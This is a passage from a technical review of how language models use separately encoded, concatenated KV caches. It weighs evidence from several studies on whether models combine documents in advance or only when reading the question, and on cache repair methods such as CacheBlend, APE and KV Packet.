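Yao and colleagues give an example of two separate one-sentence passages about the World Cup goals of Lionel Messi and Cristiano Ronaldo. The first credits Messi with 13 goals, and the second credits "Cristiano" with 8. If the model reads the second passage after the first, the second passage's tokens could gain at least three things.

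- **The comparison.** The token "8" can attend to "13" and store that it is the smaller number, or that the difference is five. The question's tokens would then only have to look this up.
- **The kind of fact.** The second sentence has the same form as the first, so its tokens could store that it is another entry in a list of scorers.
- **The identity of the player.** "Cristiano" is the first word of its passage. Because tokens attend only to earlier text, its entry contains nothing about football if the model encodes the passage alone. After the sentence about Messi, the same word could already stand for the footballer. The question calls him "Ronaldo", so this might make him easier to find.

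Only the comparison combines two facts into a new one, and the model can compute it while processing the question's tokens, since both totals are in the concatenated cache. The failed answer suggests that the missing comparison was not the main problem. A model that lacked only this result should have guessed and named the wrong player or number. Instead it began to discuss the question, remarking that it asks for information about World Cups and that both names are well known, and never compared the totals. The other two kinds of information may have been missing, or the concatenated cache may have differed too much from anything the model encountered in training.

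The example's question also differs between the illustration, where it is who scored more goals, and the accompanying text, where it is how many more Messi scored. The answer after joint encoding names Messi but gives no number, so it fits only the question in the illustration.

In a broader test, on two sets of questions that draw on several texts, Yao and colleagues found that joint encoding's lead over concatenation grew with the number of relevant passages. They attribute this to more cross-references between passages. But more passages also mean more surplus attention sinks, which would widen the gap even if no passage contained anything relevant to another. They concede that plain concatenation works when passages attend little to one another, as the parts of a prompt template often do. Recomputing under 15% of the tokens was typically enough to restore answer quality, so most tokens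 in the later passages can hardly have held anything essential from the earlier ones.

### Examples that draw on earlier examples

Prompts that teach a task by example offer a cleaner test. A prompt might list "France, Paris" and "Canada, Ottawa" before ending with "Japan". The model then has to answer "Tokyo". The examples come before the query, much as documents come before a question. If late binding holds, the model should process each example separately and combine them only when it reaches the query.

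Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, tested this on Gemma 2 models by cutting links between positions. To cut the link from one word to another, they replaced the keys and values that the second word reads from the first with keys and values from a prompt of random words. All other words still read the original ones. Cutting a link shows whether the model needs the information that passes along it, which attention maps cannot show.

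They first kept only the links within each example, from each example's answer to the last token, and from the query to the last token. This is close to a concatenated cache but stricter, because the query word could not read the examples either. Then they restored the links from each example's answer to the answers of later examples, all of which lie before the query. The table gives the accuracy with ten examples.

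| Task | 2B: all links | 2B: examples apart | 2B: answers linked | 27B: all links | 27B: examples apart | 27B: answers linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalize a word | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| Name a country's capital | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Put a verb in the past tense | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Copy a word | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
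| Name an athlete's sport | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

The capitalization task is the strongest evidence that examples are combined before the query arrives. When the examples are processed separately, both models fail on about half the words or more. Adding links among the examples, all of which form before the query, restores most of the accuracy. In the 2-billion-parameter model, these links work mainly in the lower half of the layers, and the last token gathers the results in the middle and upper layers. Bakalova and colleagues call the two stages contextualizing and aggregating.

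The pattern is different for capitals. The smaller model reached 0.80 only when the researchers also linked each country to the next one. The last of those links runs from an example to the query, so part of the recovery is ordinary reading at the time of the question. In the larger model, keeping the examples apart lowered the score by only nine points, so the need for links between examples does not simply grow with model size.

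The researchers also tested what information the links carry. Accuracy hardly changed when they fed a link words from other valid examples of the same task, but it fell when they used words of another type. So the entry for "Ottawa" takes in the information that earlier answers were also capitals, and sometimes what the task is, but the later steps don't use the fact that an earlier answer was "Paris". In the Messi example, this would correspond to the kind of fact, not the comparison.

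Combining examples mattered more when individual examples were misleading. Some English verbs, such as "put", have the same form in the present and the past, so an example with "put" fits both a past-tense task and a copying task. When seven of the ten examples used such verbs, the smaller model still gave the past tense in 95% of cases if the examples were processed together, but in 56% if they were processed separately. Most of the errors in the separate case were copies of the verb it was given. Linking each example to the next raised accuracy to 68%, and a wider set of links, including some through the separators between words, raised it to 90%.

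The researchers tested whether the clear examples correct the ambiguous ones by replacing what the last token reads from each group. Accuracy stayed at 90% when the last token read the ambiguous examples as they would look in a prompt without any clear ones, which suggests that they did not need correcting. Accuracy fell to 46% when it read the clear examples as they would look in a prompt without any ambiguous ones. The clear examples had evidently taken up information that ambiguous ones were present, and without it they could not outweigh the ambiguous examples at the end.

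This contradicts the document claim, at least if a two-word example counts as a document. A later example's cache entry contains information from earlier ones, and the answer depends on that information. The answer claim still holds, because the model works out the task in advance but cannot look up "Tokyo" until it has read "Japan".

The need for such preparation may also depend on how many layers a model has. Bakalova and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to infer a linear rule from examples, with some links missing throughout training. Keeping the examples apart badly hurt the shallow models' performance, but allowing links among the outputs removed almost all of the harm. They had expected shallow models to rely more on such links because the last token has fewer layers in which to combine the examples itself. Large language models have many layers, so the question's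 tokens have more opportunity to combine information late.

### Attention without a result that the model uses

When two passages are encoded jointly, a token in the second may attend strongly to the first, and its vector may then contain information from the first passage. Neither would show that any later token reads this information, or that the answer would change without it.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested the difference with rhymes. They gave models the first line of a couplet, ending in a word such as "fright", and let them write the second. The line break after "fright" is a natural place to prepare a rhyme. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested (27 to 70 billion parameters), probes predicted the coming rhyme word much better from the vector at the line break than from the vectors of the words that followed.

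Ma and Rui then replaced the vector at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of cases. In the Qwen and Llama models, almost nothing changed. Replacing the vector of the first line's last word did change their rhymes, so these models looked back at that word when generating the rhyme and did not use the information held at the line break. Ma and Rui suggest that this information may accumulate there simply because the line break attends to the rhyme word.

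In Gemma-3-27B, a head's attention weights reveal little about its effect on the output, even where the model does use the information. Three heads at the line break put 95% to 99% of their attention on the rhyme word, but replacing the output of all three changed almost no rhymes. When the researchers also replaced the output of the next two heads, which put much less of their attention on the word, 46% of the rhymes switched.

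Some other models also use the line break, but preparation varies between models that perform the same task. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that an internal feature of Gemma 2 9B for words that rhyme with "night" is also active at the first line break, and that researchers can change the rhyme by intervening there. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not active at the line break, and intervening there does not change the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen describe earlier work in which Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyme such as "rabbit" in advance and built the line toward it, but they found little such planning in Qwen-3 models.

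Cutting a link can also lead to the opposite mistake, making information seem unused when it takes another route. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, the researchers stopped the answer token from attending to the question. This measured only the direct reading, because the tokens in between had already copied some of the question's content and the answer token could still read them.

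Under joint encoding, document B's cache entries could carry information from document A in the same way. If researchers hid A from the question's tokens and the model could still answer a question about A, then B's entries must contain the information and the model must be able to read it there, though it might normally read A directly. Concatenating separately computed caches instead keeps A's information out of B's entries and still lets the question's tokens read A directly.

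## How much performance survives when caches are joined

Documents in a concatenated cache have exchanged no information, so the performance that survives joining is a lower bound on what a model can achieve by combining documents only when it reads the cache. The drop in performance is an upper bound on how much depends on combining them earlier, because part of the drop may come from other effects of joining, such as surplus attention sinks.

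### Scoring against a model without documents

Models often know an answer before they read anything, so raw accuracy overstates what they get from a cache. In *Where Should a KV-Cache Repair Budget Go?*, Peng, Tang and Jia (2026) asked Qwen3-8B 800 trivia questions and supplied thirty passages with each, one of which contained the answer. The model answered 63% correctly without any passages, 75% after joint encoding, and 39% from a concatenated cache with corrected positions. The concatenated cache gave about half the accuracy of joint encoding, which was worse than giving the model no passages. Joined caches were also worse than no passages for all three models on both sets of general-knowledge questions in the study, and the models answered incorrectly 47% to 75% of the questions they could answer from memory.

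Shi and colleagues therefore score a method by performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the documents' benefit that remains:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{S_{\text{concatenated}} - S_{\text{no documents}}}{S_{\text{joint}} - S_{\text{no documents}}}$$

The scores $S$ are F1 scores, which measure the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer from 0 to 1. A PGR of 0 means the model does only as well as it does without documents, and 1 means it does as well as after joint encoding. The PGR is negative when the model does worse than without documents, as in the trivia example, where the accuracies give (39 − 63)/(75 − 63) = −2. That value looks extreme because the passages added only 12 points under joint encoding, so a PGR should always be reported with the size of this gap.

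For example, multi-hop questions need facts from more than one document. With joint encoding, Qwen3-8B's F1 on these questions is .338 higher than it is without the documents. With a concatenated cache, it is only about .01 higher, or 3% of that gain.

If the document claim is strictly true, PGR should be near 1 for every kind of question. If models instead combine documents in advance, joining caches should mostly preserve performance on questions about a single fact but lower it on multi-hop questions.

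### Five models after position correction

Shi and colleagues tested five models on 2,150 questions: 1,000 about scientific papers, 150 about other long documents, and 1,000 multi-hop questions about Wikipedia articles. For each question, each model encoded between 2 and 43 pieces separately and then answered from its own joined caches. The table gives the PGR after position correction alone. The last two columns show how much the documents added to the F1 score on multi-hop questions.

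| Model | Scientific papers | Single documents | Multi-hop | F1 added, joint encoding | F1 added, concatenated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | .75 | .65 | .41 | .289 | .118 |
| Qwen3-4B | .50 | .41 | .32 | .353 | .112 |
| Qwen3-8B | .57 | .40 | .03 | .338 | .010 |
| Qwen3-14B | .65 | .58 | .19 | .327 | .063 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | .68 | .71 | .10 | .316 | .030 |
| Mean | .63 | .55 | .21 | | |

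The averages fall in the order that advance computation predicts. But multi-hop scores should be lower even in a model that combines nothing in advance, because each question needs at least two successful readings. For a rough estimate of the multi-hop score, we can treat the PGR on single documents as the chance of reading one fact correctly and square it. Llama's .65 gives an estimate of .42, close to its actual score of .41. Qwen3-4B scores above its estimate, while Qwen3-30B-A3B scores only .10 against an estimate of .51. A PGR is not really a probability, and the questions come from different datasets, but the large Qwen model's single-document score clearly does not explain its low multi-hop score.

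The contrast between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B is just as hard to explain with either view alone. The two models are about the same size and gain a similar amount from the documents under joint encoding, but on multi-hop questions one keeps two-fifths of that gain when caches are joined and the other keeps almost none. Size does not explain the differences either, since the smallest model comes second. How well a model combines separately cached documents must therefore depend on its training or on details of its design, so a result from one model is weak evidence about attention in general.

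Shi and colleagues cut the documents in the "single documents" column, as well as the scientific papers, into windows of 512 tokens and encoded each window alone. A window may begin in the middle of an argument and refer to "this method" when the method's name is in the previous window. The loss of about two-fifths on these questions may therefore come partly from missing information that the model would have carried from one window to the next, even where the question asks for one fact.

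### A larger model with whole documents

*KV-Repurpose* (Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi, 2026) used much longer pieces and a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. It also included the scientific-paper questions, but kept each paper as one piece, so no cache lacked information from an earlier document. The model's F1 was .42 with either a reused cache or joint encoding, and .04 without the paper, so the PGR is 1. The result shows that a cache still works in a new prompt, and it suggests that much of the loss Shi and colleagues found on such papers comes from splitting them up.

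A test by Shi and colleagues supports the same conclusion. One copy of Qwen3-8B read the documents and wrote a note, and a second copy answered from the note's cache. Without position correction, the second copy scored lower than a model with no documents. With position correction, its scores came close to those it reached when it encoded the note itself.

GPT-OSS-120B does lose performance with several documents. The table shows its F1 scores on three sets of multi-hop questions and the PGR calculated from them.

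| Questions | No documents | Joint encoding | Concatenated | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | .11 | .71 | .60 | .82 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | .12 | .80 | .50 | .56 |
| MuSiQue | .11 | .61 | .40 | .58 |

The multi-hop questions in the tests of the five smaller models also came from HotpotQA, and the best PGR there was .41. GPT-OSS-120B is larger, but it also writes out its reasoning before it answers. Every token of that reasoning can read all the documents and the reasoning so far, so the model can look up one fact, write it down, and use it to find the next. This gives late combination many more steps than a short answer does. Ikeda and colleagues did not test the model without reasoning, so their results can't separate the effect of size from that of reasoning.

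### Changing only the surrounding documents

To find out what causes the loss, Peng and colleagues kept the document with the answer fixed, along with its place in the prompt, and changed only the documents around it. They used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and four datasets: sessions of long conversations (LoCoMo), two sets of general-knowledge questions (NQ-Open and TriviaQA), and requests for a suitable programming interface, or API (Gorilla). In all four, a single document contains the answer. The surrounding documents were of three kinds:

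- prose from Thoreau's *Walden*, cut to the same lengths
- unrelated documents of the same kind, such as passages retrieved for other questions
- documents similar to the one with the answer, such as a search engine might return for the question.

They kept only questions that the model got wrong without documents and right after joint encoding with each of the three surroundings. This left between 36 and 151 questions for each model and dataset. Retention, $R$, is the share of these questions that the model still answers from a concatenated cache with corrected positions. Joint encoding has a retention of 1 by construction, so the loss with similar documents splits into three parts:

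$$1 - R_{\text{similar}} = \underbrace{(1 - R_{\text{prose}})}_{\text{universal}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{prose}} - R_{\text{unrelated}})}_{\text{same-category}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{unrelated}} - R_{\text{similar}})}_{\text{similarity}}$$

Qwen3-8B lost 43% of the NQ-Open questions when text from *Walden* surrounded the answer, another 23% when the surrounding text was unrelated passages, and another 19% when it was similar passages, for a total of 85%. The table gives the range across the three models.

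| Dataset | Total loss | Universal | Same-category | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | .19 to .47 | .11 to .31 | −.11 to .19 | −.06 to .16 |
| NQ-Open | .82 to .85 | .43 to .72 | −.04 to .23 | .10 to .19 |
| TriviaQA | .73 to .80 | .25 to .33 | .13 to .25 | .17 to .31 |
| Gorilla | .94 to 1.00 | .18 to .92 | .08 to .82 | −.06 to .00 |

The selection makes the losses look somewhat larger than they are, because it leaves out any question that the model answers only from the concatenated cache. But on the full sets of general-knowledge questions, accuracy fell by 33 to 46 percentage points. The larger models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, did no better. They failed on 72% to 79% of the selected general-knowledge questions and at least 90% of the API requests.

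Neither view easily explains the results on the universal part. *Walden* adds nothing to a passage about an actress, so a model has hardly anything useful to compute in advance, and a model that combines information late only needs to find one fact in one passage. Yet the models lost between 11% and 92% of the questions. Mistral-7B did worst, on the API requests, where 93% of its wrong answers described the prose instead of naming an API. These losses suggest that the concatenated cache disturbs the model in a way that has little to do with combining documents.

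The effect of similarity fits advance computation better. When a model reads two similar passages together, the tokens of the later passage can encode how it differs from the earlier one, which makes the passages easier to distinguish when the model processes the question. Encoding the passages separately removes that information. On the general-knowledge questions, similar passages increased the loss in all six combinations of model and dataset, and the increase was statistically significant in five. In the conversations, the increase was significant only for Qwen3-8B. No increase could appear in the API requests, because unrelated documents had already reduced retention to zero.

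A defender of late binding has two replies. First, separate encoding can duplicate the model's ordering marks, and similar passages contain more candidates that fit a duplicated mark. Second, any disturbance that makes the right passage harder to find will do more damage when the other passages contain plausible wrong answers, such as another actress, than when they come from *Walden*, which contains no such alternative.

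The wrong answers show this confusion. The models named a person, place or number that occurred only in one of the other passages on 40% to 63% of the selected questions when the passages were similar, and on 8% to 40% when they were unrelated. Part of the difference arises because the models refused to answer more often when the passages were unrelated. Among wrong answers that were not refusals, such naming was still more common with similar passages in all six combinations, but the difference was significant in only three. Replacing the rival names with general words such as "a person" recovered only some of the lost answers, so the names alone don't explain the whole loss.

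Peng and colleagues also measured which document received the most total attention from the question's tokens. In a concatenated cache, this was usually the last document before the question, and the document with the answer got the most attention in at most 12.5% of cases. Ignoring the first tokens of each document and the lower layers raised this to at most 18.8%. After joint encoding, the same measures usually picked the right document more often, in one case 89% of the time. The samples have only 11 to 52 questions each, and attention weights do not prove what a model uses, but the results suggest that the models often fail to find the right document, a step that comes before combining facts.

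### Shorter pieces and more pieces

The token claim makes a stronger prediction than the document claim. If each token's cache entry held only that token's own content, cutting the text into shorter pieces, even single tokens, would not reduce performance. If the entries also hold information from surrounding tokens, performance should fall as the pieces get shorter.

Most of the relevant context is nearby. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* found that when Mistral-7B reads novels, about half of its attention, excluding sinks, goes to the token itself and the 64 tokens before it. Pieces of 512 tokens therefore preserve most of these local links, while much shorter pieces would cut many of them.

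In *Attention Entropy is a Key Factor*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) cut contexts of about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens into between 2 and 64 pieces and encoded each piece separately with Llama-3.1-8B, without fine-tuning. They varied both the context length and the number of pieces, so we can compare different numbers of pieces of the same length, or different lengths with the same number of pieces. The table does this for two tasks: labelling a text after seeing many labelled examples, and finding an item planted in a long context. The percentages are shares of the score with joint encoding, without subtracting what the model would score with no context.

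| Number of pieces | Tokens per piece (about) | Labelling from examples | Finding a planted item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 66% | 79% |
| 8 | 1,000 | 67% | 41% |
| 16 | 1,000 | 64% | 2% |
| 8 | 500 | 53% | 26% |
| 8 | 2,000 | 83% | 43% |

The two tasks give different results. For labelling, performance depends on the length of the pieces and hardly at all on their number. This fits the finding by Bakalova and colleagues that later examples take up information from earlier ones before the query arrives, because the model reads more examples together in a longer piece. With the shortest pieces, of about 64 tokens, only 9% of the joint score remained, which is strong evidence against the token claim.

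How many planted items the model finds depends far more on the number of pieces than on their length. It found four-fifths of the items with four pieces and almost none with sixteen. Neither view predicts this failure, because a planted item needs no information from any other piece. The failure must have another cause, possibly the way positions are assigned. Zhang and colleagues gave all pieces the same range of positions instead of numbering them consecutively, so with sixteen pieces, sixteen tokens can share one position. The model's training included no such inputs.

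This problem also makes the labelling result less certain, though it can't easily explain why the score stayed the same when the number of pieces rose from four to sixteen.

Zhang and colleagues also tested questions with retrieved documents. With a context of 4,000 tokens, the model scored 61 when the context was encoded jointly and 45 when it was encoded in 64 separate pieces. This drop may understate how much splitting hurts the model's use of the documents, because much of the 45 may come from what the model learned in training. Some of the questions are from TriviaQA, and a Llama model of the same size, fine-tuned to follow instructions, answered 72% of Peng and colleagues' TriviaQA questions without any passages.

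If each piece were a single token, its cache entries would have to be computed with no context. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* comes closest to testing this. It reports that the stored keys and values of a distant passage already encode its word order, and that the model can read the passage only with the values it computed itself. A wrong value does more harm than a missing one. If the values held only each token's identity, they would contain no information about word order.

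The widening gap that Yao and colleagues found also suggests that the number of pieces matters. Peng and colleagues found that more pieces led to a larger loss even in a Llama-based model that other researchers had fine-tuned to read separately encoded documents. With ten documents, the model answered 67% of a set of questions after joint encoding and 50% from separate caches. With thirty documents, the figures were 68% and 35%, so the loss nearly doubled.

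Adding documents adds surplus sinks, more wrong answers that compete with the right one, and possibly more missing links between relevant passages. Ikeda and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of missing links by giving GPT-OSS-120B only the passages relevant to each multi-hop question. The model had selected these passages beforehand with the help of the reference answer. The table shows how much F1 the model lost by reading them separately.

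| Questions | All passages | Relevant passages only |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | .11 | .04 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | .30 | .21 |
| MuSiQue | .21 | .13 |

Removing the irrelevant passages eliminated between a third and two-thirds of the loss. Missing connections between relevant passages cannot explain that part, since the relevant passages were present in both cases. The remaining loss is more likely to come from the absence of information that the model would have combined in advance. With only a few passages left, all of them relevant, the loss on 2WikiMultihopQA was still about a quarter of the joint score.

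### Compression as a control

A model might partly succeed with a concatenated cache simply because it tolerates many kinds of damage, in which case its success would be little evidence of how documents are stored. Shi and colleagues provide a useful comparison, because they also compressed the concatenated caches. They either dropped some of the tokens, using SnapKV or Knorm to choose which ones, or rounded every stored number to 4 bits. The table gives the average PGR of the five models.

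| Treatment of the concatenated cache | Scientific papers | Single documents | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position correction only | .63 | .55 | .21 |
| Also drop a quarter of the tokens (SnapKV) | .60 | .49 | .21 |
| Also drop half of the tokens (SnapKV) | .55 | .43 | .22 |
| Also drop half of the tokens (Knorm) | .39 | .27 | .16 |
| Also round to 4 bits | .54 | .48 | −.03 |

When SnapKV removed half of the stored tokens, the models kept about four-fifths or more of their previous benefit. A cache holds a good deal that the model can do without, and it can still be useful when quite badly damaged. A PGR of .55 on single documents is therefore weak evidence that each piece is a self-contained unit.

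Joining nevertheless reduced performance more than dropping half of the tokens with SnapKV. Joining lost .37 of the gap on scientific papers and .45 on single documents, and dropping tokens afterwards lost a further .08 and .12. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the compression came second, when there was less performance left to lose. Compressing jointly encoded caches would have given a cleaner measure, but Shi and colleagues did not test this.

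Rounding blurs every entry a little and removes no particular connection between documents, yet it did the most harm on multi-hop questions, where it wiped out the whole remaining benefit. Multi-hop questions may therefore be fragile in general, and a large loss on them need not mean that the model has lost something it had computed in advance. The models again differed widely. Rounding took Qwen3-4B from .32 to −.39 on these questions, much worse than with no documents, while Llama-3.1-8B fell only from .41 to .38. Qwen3-4B had tolerated joining almost as well as Llama, so a model's tolerance for one kind of damage does not predict its tolerance for another.

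## Whether the loss is missing information or an unfamiliar input

Joining caches can lower performance for two reasons. First, the joined cache lacks whatever the model would have computed for later documents by attending to earlier ones. Second, it differs from the caches the model was trained with, partly because it has extra attention sinks, so the model may read it badly even when it contains everything needed to answer the question. Only the first reason counts against late binding, because a failure caused by an unfamiliar cache doesn't show where the model normally combines documents.

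Engineers have devised many repairs for concatenated caches, and these can serve as experiments. If a repair raises the score without passing information between documents, the model can recover that part of the loss without the information that joint encoding would have carried between them. A repair that does pass information between documents is harder to interpret, because it usually also makes the cache more familiar to the model.

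To compare repairs, we can calculate the share of the loss that each one removes:

$$r = \frac{S_{\text{repaired}} - S_{\text{concatenated}}}{S_{\text{joint}} - S_{\text{concatenated}}}$$

This differs from PGR, which starts from the score without documents. With position correction alone, the five models that Shi and colleagues tested had a mean PGR of .21 on multi-hop questions, so the loss was .79. A repair that raised the PGR to .60 would remove about half of that loss.

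### Repairs that pass nothing between documents

The simplest repair puts the same few tokens in front of each document while the model encodes it, so the sink forms on those tokens instead of the start of the document. *Fine-Tuning a KV Cache Concatenation-Aware Model or Recomputing KV Caches?* (Tachibana, Miyashita and Deguchi, 2026) describes one such method, Link0, and credits it to Hu and colleagues, who built the cache-reuse system EPIC. Shi and colleagues tested LegoLink, also from EPIC, which recomputes the first $k$ tokens of every document after the first. With $k = 0$ it recomputes nothing, yet its mean PGR on multi-hop questions is .37, so it must change something besides the positions. This setting is most likely Link0.

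*APE* also uses a shared prefix, and it makes two adjustments to how later tokens read the cache. Yang and colleagues found that attention in a jointly encoded text concentrates on neighbouring tokens, while in joined caches it spreads more evenly over tokens from all the documents. *APE* therefore divides the attention scores of document tokens by a temperature below one, which widens the differences between them. Suppose a useful token scores 3 and four others score 2 each. The useful token gets 40% of the attention. With a temperature of 0.5, the scores become 6 and 4, and its share rises to 65%. But the sum of the scores' exponentials also grows, from about 50 to 622, so the documents would draw attention away from the question's own tokens. The second adjustment, a scaling factor, offsets this growth.

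These two adjustments don't change the stored keys and values, so any information they help the model use was already in the separate caches. The mean multi-hop PGR with *APE* is .50, and the gain over position correction is statistically significant for all five models. On scientific papers, *APE* doesn't help on average (.61, against .63 for position correction). Yang and colleagues report that *APE* preserves 98% of joint encoding's performance on retrieval tasks, but that figure is a ratio of raw scores, not a PGR.

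*KV Packet* goes further and trains the text that surrounds a document. Chen and colleagues put eight trained vectors before each document and eight after it, in place of word embeddings, so the model processes them like ordinary tokens. Every document gets the same sixteen vectors, and the model encodes each wrapped document alone. To train the vectors, the researchers first let the model read several documents jointly and write an answer. The model then assigns probabilities to the words of that same answer while reading the joined caches of the wrapped documents. Training changes only the sixteen vectors, and minimizes

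$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_t^{\text{joint}} \,\|\, P_t^{\text{joined}}\big)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first. Because the vectors are fixed before the model encodes any document, they cannot carry information from one document to another. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, *KV Packet* has a mean multi-hop PGR of .52, the best of the three repairs. It removes 39% of the loss, compared with 36% for *APE* and 20% for LegoLink with $k = 0$.

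A prefix alone sometimes helps much less. Peng and colleagues encoded every document after the prompt's instruction, and their models still could no longer answer most of the selected general-knowledge questions. When they put another 512 tokens of similar text in front of each document during encoding, the share of questions that the models still answered rose from .15–.18 to .17–.22 on NQ-Open and from .20–.27 to .34–.42 on TriviaQA. Surplus sinks at the start of each document therefore can't explain most of the loss in these tests.

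### What a trained wrapper repairs

Chen and colleagues suspected that most of the damage comes from the boundaries between documents, since retrieved documents tend to be self-contained. They tested this with Llama-3.1-8B on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, separately adding the wrappers and the attention between documents.

| Attention between documents | Wrappers | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | .215 |
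| no | yes | .423 |
| yes | yes | .443 |
| yes | no | .460 |

The wrappers removed 85% of the loss. Restoring attention between documents while keeping the wrappers recovered another .020 (95% confidence interval .004 to .036), or 8% of the loss. The last 7% was recovered only when the researchers took the wrappers away. Chen and colleagues trained the wrappers for separate encoding, so the wrappers may slightly disturb joint encoding, and attention between documents could contribute somewhat more than 8%.

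A trained wrapper may do more than mark a boundary, so this result is weaker evidence for the unfamiliar-input explanation than it looks. Chen and colleagues also tried wrappers made of one repeated token. A double line break raised the HotpotQA score from .24 to .32, compared with .44 for trained vectors, while the marker that opens a text lowered it to zero. Vectors trained on short biographies raised the score on questions about biographies from .06 to .96, but lowered the HotpotQA score to .18. If the vectors only absorbed surplus attention, the choice of training texts should matter less. The eight vectors after the document can also attend to all of it, so the model might store a summary there in a form that suits the expected questions. Such a summary contains nothing from other documents, but it could raise the score without undoing any damage from joining.

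Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) got much smaller gains in *CacheRepair*. They trained *KV Packet* on 512 examples from a general collection of retrieved texts and then tested it on HotpotQA, also with Llama-3.1-8B. F1 rose from .439 to .509, while joint encoding reached .680, so the wrappers removed 29% of the loss instead of 85%. More training examples would probably not close the gap. When they used 8,192 examples with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, scores did not improve significantly on any of the four test sets. The choice of training texts may explain more of the difference, but the set-ups also differ in other ways, as the joint encoding scores (.46 and .68) show. The 85% is therefore better read as what wrappers can achieve when trained for the task.

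An experiment with larger packets helps separate the effect of the number of boundaries from the effect of needing several facts. Chen and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B twenty documents and 100 multi-hop questions from MuSiQue. They also wrote a direct version of each question, limited to the last step. With one document per packet, the model kept 57% of its joint score on the multi-hop questions and 70% on the direct ones. With up to four consecutive documents per packet, it kept 89% and 92%.

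Having fewer boundaries seems to help in itself, since the direct questions, which need fewer facts, also improved a good deal. The gain on multi-hop questions might also come from information passing between documents in the same packet. But once there were few boundaries, needing several facts reduced the model's performance only a little further.

### Repairs that let information through

CacheBlend, the system by Yao and colleagues, recomputes a few of the stored tokens. It processes the documents with full attention at an early layer and compares the resulting keys and values with the stored ones. It then recomputes the tokens that differ most, usually about 15%, through the remaining layers. A recomputed token can attend to all earlier documents, while the other tokens keep their entries from separate encoding. LegoLink with $k = 2$ also recomputes a few tokens, but always the first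 two of each document, which were about 0.4% of the tokens in the tests by Shi and colleagues.

If missing information causes most of the loss, these repairs should do better than the ones that pass nothing. The table gives the multi-hop PGR for each model.

| Model | Position correction | LegoLink, k = 0 | APE | KV Packet | LegoLink, k = 2 | CacheBlend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | .41 | .42 | .52 | .61 | .39 | .33 |
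| Qwen3-4B | .32 | .29 | .55 | .54 | .51 | .45 |
| Qwen3-8B | .03 | .40 | .49 | .47 | .50 | .44 |
| Qwen3-14B | .19 | .27 | .50 | .56 | .43 | .39 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | .10 | .45 | .42 | .41 | .49 | .57 |
| Mean | .21 | .37 | .50 | .52 | .46 | .44 |

On average, CacheBlend and LegoLink with $k = 2$ score lower than *APE* and *KV Packet*, which pass nothing between documents. For Llama, CacheBlend scores lower even than position correction alone. Only the largest Qwen model does clearly better with CacheBlend than with any other repair. Qwen3-8B has a PGR of .03 after position correction, but *APE* brings it close to .5 without giving the model any new information. Much of the weakness that looked like heavy dependence on advance computation must therefore have come from how the model read the joined cache.

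These comparisons don't rule out missing information, because CacheBlend restores only part of it. Most tokens' entries stay unchanged, and even the recomputed tokens attend to entries that still lack that information. Wang and colleagues also tested recomputing more tokens. With Qwen2.5-14B on HotpotQA, recomputing 10% of the tokens removed about a fifth of the loss, less than *KV Packet* did, but recomputing 60% removed about 86%. Both explanations predict this trend, since a cache becomes more complete and more familiar as more of its tokens are encoded jointly.

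LegoLink with $k = 2$ recomputes two tokens per document and removes about a third of the loss. This gain is unlikely to come mainly from restoring missing information. The two tokens can store something about earlier documents, but the rest of the document keeps its old cache entries and cannot use it. A simpler explanation is that recomputation removes the surplus attention sinks, because the two tokens are no longer the first ones the model processes.

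Part of CacheBlend's gain may have the same source. Tachibana and colleagues examined one prompt of 64,000 tokens and found that CacheBlend reduced the large deviations in the keys, which came mainly from sinks and from the separators between documents. But the choice of tokens also matters. In a related test, Shi and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer from reports that other copies of the model had written. Recomputing a random 15% of the tokens lost most of the gain in the cases where joining did the most harm.

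The two repairs also work well together. Of the questions that Peng and colleagues selected, the models kept 24% to 38% from NQ-Open and 49% to 55% from TriviaQA with the best way of recomputing 10% of the tokens. When the researchers also encoded each document after some unrelated text, the best combinations kept 41% to 63% and 68% to 78%. The unrelated text alone had helped little on NQ-Open, so its effect seems to depend on what else is wrong with the cache. This makes it hard to credit each repair with recovering a separate part of the loss.

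### Predicting the missing part

*CacheRepair* corrects every token in the cache without running the language model on the documents again. Wang and colleagues trained a separate network of 9 to 159 million parameters to do this for language models of 3 to 14 billion parameters.

1. For each token, the network compresses the stored keys and values from all layers into one short vector and combines it with the token's embedding.
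2. The vectors pass through five to seven attention blocks. A token can attend to its whole document and to earlier documents, but not to later ones.
3. The network outputs a correction for every stored key and value, and the system adds these to the concatenated cache.
4. The language model reads the question and answers from the corrected cache.

Wang and colleagues encoded 50,000 sets of documents both jointly and separately, and trained the network to predict the difference between the two caches. The network never receives the question, so any information it passes from one document to another is combined in advance, though by this network rather than by the language model.

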